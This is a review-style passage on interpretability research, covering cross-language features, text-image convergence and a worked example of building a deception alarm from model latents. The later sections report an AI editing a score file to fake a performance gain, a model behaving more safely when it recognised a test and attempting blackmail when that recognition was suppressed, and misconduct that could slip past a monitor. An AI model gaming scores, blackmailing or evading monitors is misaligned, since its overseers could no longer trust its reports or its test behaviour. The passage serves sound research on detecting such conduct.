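It is less certain whether the models match people better on senses than on movements. Xu and colleagues also compared how the ratings arrange words relative to each other. For example, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". OpenAI's models matched people only slightly worse on sensory scales than on the general ones, but much worse on movement scales. Google's models matched people much worse on both than on the general scales, with no significant difference between sensory and movement scales.

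GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, matched people better on scales related to vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi single out concreteness and how easy a word is to picture. Images are a plausible reason, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other ways, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing the original CLIP with the original DINO. Abdou and colleagues found no major difference on colour between text-only models and two models trained on text with images or video, but they call those experiments preliminary. A better test would train the same model twice on the same text, once with images added.

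A model may also represent something that its ratings fail to express. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a recent study in which further training on some of the human sensory and movement ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of these properties. The extra training might have helped the model use information it already had, or it might have supplied new information, since the human ratings describe what people sense and do. To tell which, researchers would have to probe the model for sensory properties before the extra training and compare the result with a floor such as Garg's.

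### Features that serve several languages

A feature that depends on the vocabulary or grammar of English should not work in Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their attribution graphs contained many of the same latents for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with other latents that determined the language of the answer.

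They measured sharing more generally using paragraphs and their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 60 latents are active in the English version, 50 in the French version and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/(60 + 50 − 30), or 0.375. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output, where a model has to handle the words of a particular language. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. But English was still privileged, because the shared latents had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages.

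Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) also report that language models share features for grammatical concepts across quite different languages. Bayazit and colleagues tracked how this sharing develops during BLOOM-1B's training. For each of English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, they picked the ten latents with the largest effect on subject-verb agreement, then counted how many each pair of languages shared.

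The languages already shared some latents after 6 billion training tokens. Overlap between the four European languages fell slightly by 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, though the model's accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints. At the first of these checkpoints, many important latents served only one language, such as one for English main verbs, and those that served several mostly responded to punctuation. A latent for the word "boss" in several languages mattered at the first two checkpoints, and latents for more complex constructions came later. This fits the constructed account, with training combining language-specific features into more general ones, but the researchers did not trace how any shared latent formed.

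Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages. Most of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation and brackets, which is very weak evidence of shared grammar. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the European languages share more latents because they have a common alphabet and simpler, more similar agreement rules. In Hindi, for example, a verb may agree with its object instead of its subject, depending on its aspect, and Hindi's most important latents carried more information about both. Counting only the top ten latents also misses any shared latent that ranks below tenth in one language. All the latents came from one middle layer.

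A latent that works in both English and Chinese is unlikely to depend on either language's spelling or word order. It could still depend on language in other ways, since the training text may contain translations that link the two, and speakers of both languages describe many of the same things. Researchers could check this by training a separate model on each language and seeing whether the same feature forms in both.

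### Whether text and image models converge

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. They reasoned that text and images both reflect the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind what we perceive.

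Text and image models have different units, so we can't compare their activations directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model treats as similar. They gave pictures to an image model and their captions to a text model, then found each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both models. The score is the proportion of neighbours the two models share, averaged over all items. In this invented example, *k* is 1.

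| Item | Nearest neighbour in the image model | Nearest neighbour in the text model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | Yes |
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Orange | No |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Racket | No |
| Racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | Yes |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. The image model groups the lemon with the tennis ball because both are round and yellow, while the text model groups things that people mention together. With *n* items, choosing neighbours at random would give an average score of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 1/3 here.

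Huh and colleagues found that language models and image models agreed more about which items are similar when either model was better. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and measured the average share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. The best scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The agreement is well above chance, but it isn't obvious how much it means.

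Models could reach that score by agreeing only on broad categories. Suppose that two models sort 1,024 items into the same 16 groups of 64, such as animals, buildings and maps, but arrange the items within each group at random. Each item has 63 others in its group, so the models will share on average 10/63, or 0.16, of its ten nearest neighbours. With a hundred times as many items in the same 16 groups, the score would fall to about 0.002, even though the models hadn't changed. A score on a small collection therefore can't show whether two models agree on fine details. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test with more items from each category, or choose neighbours only within a category.

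Two very different methods can agree on coarse groups and little else, and Barenholtz's results make this a realistic concern. A text model and fixed word vectors both supported good predictions of where places are, but the information they shared was mostly which country each place is in.

There is more evidence of similarity between models that learn only from text. Lan and colleagues found that groups of related latents, such as those for emotions, had notably similar arrangements in different language models. They also cite earlier studies in which latents for the months formed a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But language models train on overlapping collections of text, which give the months in the same order. The models could be similar because they were trained on similar sentences, so we can't tell from these results whether text and images lead to the same features.

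Even a high score between text and image models would have more than one explanation. Both models might reflect how the world is, or they might agree because they learned from the same human choices, since people decide what to photograph, put the interesting object in the middle and write a caption about it. Abdou and colleagues found a possible case of the second explanation with colour. Language models' vectors matched human vision better for warm colours, such as red and yellow, than for cool ones. Other researchers had found that people communicate about warm colours more efficiently in many languages, perhaps because the objects that matter to them are more often warm in colour and the backgrounds cool. Abdou and colleagues suspect that this difference affects how people use colour words in text, and that the models learn it from that text.

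To separate the two explanations, researchers could train an image network on pictures that nobody framed or selected, such as footage from randomly placed cameras, and compare it with a text model. If the two matched as well as they do with ordinary photographs, people's choice of pictures would be a less likely explanation. The text would still reflect human selection, because it would contain only what someone had thought worth writing down.

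## What a feature's origin changes in interpretability work

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its language model deceives a user. An SAE trained on the model's middle layer has a latent labelled "text about deception", with an auto-interpretability score of 0.88. The latent could activate on the word "lie", or it could activate when one person misleads another, whatever words the text uses. In either case, the passages that activate it most could contain both deception and the word "lie", so a language model that reads only those passages might write the same label.

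### The word "lie" and the act of lying

Klotz and colleagues tested latents on pairs of images that differ in one attribute, and the same idea works for text. The company could write passages with and without the word, and with and without deception. The table shows how many of 100 passages of each kind activate two possible latents, A and B. All the numbers for these latents are invented.

| Kind of passage | Example | A | B |
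|---|---|---|---|
| Word and deception | "The brakes were fine, she said, but it was a lie." | 96 | 93 |
| Deception only | "She said the brakes were fine, though she had felt them fail that morning." | 4 | 84 |
| Word only | "The villages lie north of the river." | 91 | 6 |
| Neither | "She said the brakes had failed that morning." | 1 | 3 |

Latents A and B look alike in the first row, where most of their top examples would come from. The middle rows show that A detects a word, while B detects something closer to deceptive conduct.

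Suppose the model writes 1,000 replies, 50 of which deceive the user. Deceptive replies seldom mention lying, so assume that the word "lie" appears in only 2 of them and in 100 of the 950 honest replies. If the rates in the table still hold, an alarm based on A would flag about 4 deceptive replies and about 100 honest ones, while an alarm based on B would flag about 42 deceptive replies and about 32 honest ones.

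B still misses some deception, perhaps because the SAE has split the concept. Klotz and colleagues allow for this by matching a concept to a small group of latents. They add latents one at a time, choosing each to cover cases that the earlier ones missed, and count the concept as present if any of them is active. If another latent caught 10 of the 16 deception-only passages that B missed, the pair would catch 94, but it would also combine the false alarms of both latents.

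### Putting both latents through the tests

The four kinds of passage show what features A and B respond to, but not where these features came from. These results for the tests of origin and use are invented.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the best-matching latent from an untrained copy of the model | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Effective number of tokens, from the entropy | 1.4 | 38 |
| Decoder norm at steps 0, 1,000 and 20,000, as a share of the final norm | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.6 |
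| Main inputs from earlier layers | The token "lie" | Latents for what a speaker knows and what she says |
| Probability of "no" to "Was the seller honest?" with the latent suppressed (normally 0.90) | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The first result for A means that random weights already distinguish "lie" from other words, so the company can't treat the latent's existence as evidence that the model learned anything about lying. For B, if the best match for an arbitrary set of passages also reaches about 0.15, the company can conclude that the SAE found no equivalent of B in the untrained copy. But an SAE can miss features, so a probe tested on new passages should also fail to detect B in the untrained copy before anyone concludes that training produced it.

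The entropy rules out B being a single-word detector, but it doesn't show what B's 38 tokens have in common. A third latent might be active on "lie", "fraud", "deceive" and "trick". Training must have grouped these words, since their starting vectors are unrelated. This latent would look learned on the first two tests, but it would be useless for the alarm because it would not activate on the sentence about the brakes.

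The crosscoder's decoder norms suggest that most of B formed after step 1,000 and that it was still growing after step 20,000. They don't show when the model began to use B. A had most of its final norm at step 0. But suppose its direction at that step had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to its final direction. The company could then say that the model distinguished the word from the start, but not that the starting weights supplied A's final direction.

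Tracing shows what B is computed from. Suppose that on the sentence about the brakes, B receives 1.4 from a latent for what the seller knows, 1.1 from one for what she says, 0.3 from one for sales and −0.2 from everything else, for a total of 2.6. If B needs at least 1.8 to be active, removing either of the first two inputs makes it inactive, while removing the input for sales doesn't. If these removals have the same effects in the model itself as in the transcoder, the company can conclude that B depends on those two features. Together with the checkpoints and the untrained copy, this would be good evidence that training constructed B.

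It would not show what part words played in forming the latent. The model learned about deception from text, and sentences that call somebody a liar may have helped it group the different kinds of deception together. To find out, researchers could train a small model on text without any sentences that contain "lie", "deceive" or similar words. If a latent like B still formed, those words weren't necessary for it to form.

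The last row comes from passages that activate both latents. Suppressing B changes the answer far more than suppressing A does, so the model uses B's direction to determine whether the seller was honest. This still isn't enough for the alarm, because a crime novel would activate B too, and B may be inactive when the model itself misleads someone. The company has to test B on replies that other records show to be deceptive, such as a reply that reports success when a log shows that the program returned an error.

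### Features that are easy to name

The problem with this latent began with its label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews the methods that produce such labels. A description depends on the prompt and on the model that writes it, and is often too broad. It can also only include concepts that occur in the passages the model was given. In one early attempt, researchers had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 descriptions (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. The other neurons may respond to several things, or to one thing that nobody has a short description for.

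A labelling method that works better on features that match words can bias counts of where features come from. Imagine a layer with 1,000 features, 400 of which match an ordinary word or phrase. If the method describes 90% of those well and 20% of the rest, it yields good descriptions for 360 features that match words and 120 that don't. Researchers who study only these features would conclude that 75% match words, when the true share in the layer is 40%. They might then greatly overestimate the share of features that came from language.

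In the infant-video study, Ke and colleagues' comparison with random weights shows how many names a labelling method assigns by chance. It doesn't correct the bias toward features the method can name, because it doesn't account for learned features that the method failed to name. For a fairer count, researchers would pick latents at random, run the tests of origin on all of them, and report the unlabelled ones separately.

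The chess program AlphaZero has features that can't have come from words, because it learned by playing against itself, without human games or commentary. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its network and used chess positions to teach them to grandmasters. The players then chose better moves in new positions involving the same concepts. So people can learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone has named it, and researchers can tell from their moves whether they have learned it. But only a few players took part, and practice with difficult positions may have accounted for some of the improvement.

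John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts, because existing words come with human meanings. A new word would let researchers refer to a feature without forcing it into the nearest familiar category. It could also make the feature's origin harder to determine, because later training on text that contains the word may sharpen the feature or shift its boundary. Researchers would have to use a copy of the model saved before the word existed to establish where the feature came from.

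### How much of a model's activity can be put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much of what Claude represents is in a form that it can readily put into words. For each token, they looked for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They started from the effect that a small change in the activations at layer ℓ has on the final activations:

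J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t

**h**_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts. Token v's direction at layer ℓ is **w**_v J_ℓ, where **w**_v is the token's row in the output matrix. The method is called the Jacobian lens.

For example, suppose J_ℓ halves the first number in a two-number vector and doubles the second. If the output row for "spider" is (1, 1) and the row for "ant" is (1, −1), their lens directions are (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). An activation vector of (2, 1) scores 3 for "spider" and −1 for "ant", so "spider" ranks higher even if the model is about to output a different word.

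This method defines the verbalizable part of an activation vector as the part that a few lens directions can reproduce when added together with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once in the middle and later layers. They never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained, so nearly all the variance was outside the verbalizable part.

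The result was similar for individual concepts. The researchers obtained a vector for each concept by asking the model to talk about it and subtracting the average for other concepts. The verbalizable part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. At that percentage, a concept vector of length 10 has a verbalizable part of length about 2.5 and a remainder of length about 9.7.

The small part had most of the effect on the model's output. In one experiment, the model picked an item in a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped that item's vector for another's before the model answered. In a second, the model had to work out an unstated step, as in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The table shows how often each swap worked.

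| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer changed to match the new step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Verbalizable part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant lens strengths held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest of the vector affected the answer mainly by changing the verbalizable part in later layers.

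Gurnee and colleagues also checked how many of an SAE's latents were verbalizable. They counted a latent if its direction scored highly for a few tokens rather than weakly for many, and excluded latents that mainly predicted the next token. At most about 15% qualified. Many of the others tracked syntax or position, including one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers.

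Much competent behaviour doesn't depend on the verbalizable part of a model's representations. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those representations while the model handled a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, leaving in place those for words the model was about to say. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell, while accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero under the heaviest version of the removal.

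A model can also represent a property separately from its name. In one experiment, the researchers built a probe for past tense and removed its verbalizable part. A sentence in the past tense raised the probe's score by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the ranking but hardly moved the corresponding probe for Python code. Someone who searched for features by name would miss the past-tense result and might misread the Python one.

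The 10% figure depends on which words the lens can use. The lens has one direction per token, so it can't name anything that takes several tokens. In the researchers' example, "blackmail" appears only as "black". The researchers also trained a system to describe activations of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with short phrases. These phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal weight. We can't compare the two figures directly because of the rescaling and the change of model, but a method with more words to choose from would probably find more that is verbalizable.

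None of these figures measures the share of features that came from language. The model writes Spanish without using the lens direction for "Spanish", but it learned to do so from text, just as it learned the word. The lens calculation would also give every token a direction in an untrained transformer, so the existence of a direction for "lie" isn't evidence of learning. Gurnee and colleagues found the verbalizable structure in a model before it was trained as an assistant, but they don't know when in its earlier training the structure emerged.

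### Signs of deception without the word

The lens can pick up something closer to latent B. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false values, the lens ranked "manipulation" highly. In a model that other researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens ranked words such as "secretly" and "deliberately" highly at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests.

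In both cases the lens gave a sign of the model's own conduct, which latent B had not been shown to do. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the same words rank highly when a model is behaving honestly, and we would need to know that to use the lens as an alarm. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that training could make misconduct automatic, letting it bypass the verbalizable part as the Spanish continuation did. The lens would then show nothing unusual.

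### Does origin matter if a feature is useful?

One view is that a feature's origin changes nothing in interpretability work. The company can judge its alarm by the deception it catches and the honest replies it flags, without looking at checkpoints. Gurnee and colleagues' results are good evidence for this view. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive, and it did so in none of 180 runs. When they suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which signal that the scenario is a test, it attempted blackmail in 13. This is a valuable warning about how to interpret safety tests, and the researchers didn't need to know when those directions had formed to discover it.

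They also changed a model's behaviour this way. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when somebody interrupted a task to ask. In later tests, its average dishonesty score when reporting on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect. Suppressing 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Those directions helped explain and undo most of the change, whatever their history before the extra training.

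The opposing view is that a feature that training didn't produce can't explain what training taught the model to do. If the trained model can tell an honest seller from a dishonest one and the untrained model can't, a "lie" feature that both have doesn't explain the difference. Heap and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a sound interpretability method should score learned features differently from by-products of the data or the architecture, and that researchers should routinely compare trained models with random ones. An SAE may correctly describe what a random network computes, but that isn't what most people want to know about a trained model.

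This second view is right about what changed during training, but it goes too far if it leaves the older feature out of the explanation. Suppose a direction has a strength of 1 whenever the word "lie" appears, both before and after training. Training raises the weight a later unit gives this direction from 0 to 2, so the unit's input from it also rises from 0 to 2. The new weight explains the change, but the unit's input still depends on the old direction, and ablating it would bring that input back to 0. An explanation of how the trained model works therefore has to include both the weight and the direction.

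The argument from usefulness is only as good as the cases used to measure usefulness. If every deceptive passage in the company's test contained the word "lie", A would catch 96% of them and B 93%, and the company would wrongly pick A. A's close match in the untrained copy would be a reason to doubt it. Testing A on deception described in other words would also reveal the problem, and would be easier and more direct. That test would also expose the latent for "fraud" and "trick", which a comparison with the untrained copy would miss. Evidence about origin is most helpful when nobody can collect good examples of what the alarm has to catch, as with kinds of deception that no model has yet attempted.

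Knowing a feature's origin can also show when an alarm needs retesting. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realise the danger. In the model trained as an assistant, "WARNING" and "dangerous" ranked highly while it was still reading the message, but in the version from before that training, they appeared only once it had started to reply. An alarm that checked for those words while the model was reading the user's message would work on the later model and probably fail on the earlier one, though both have directions for the words.
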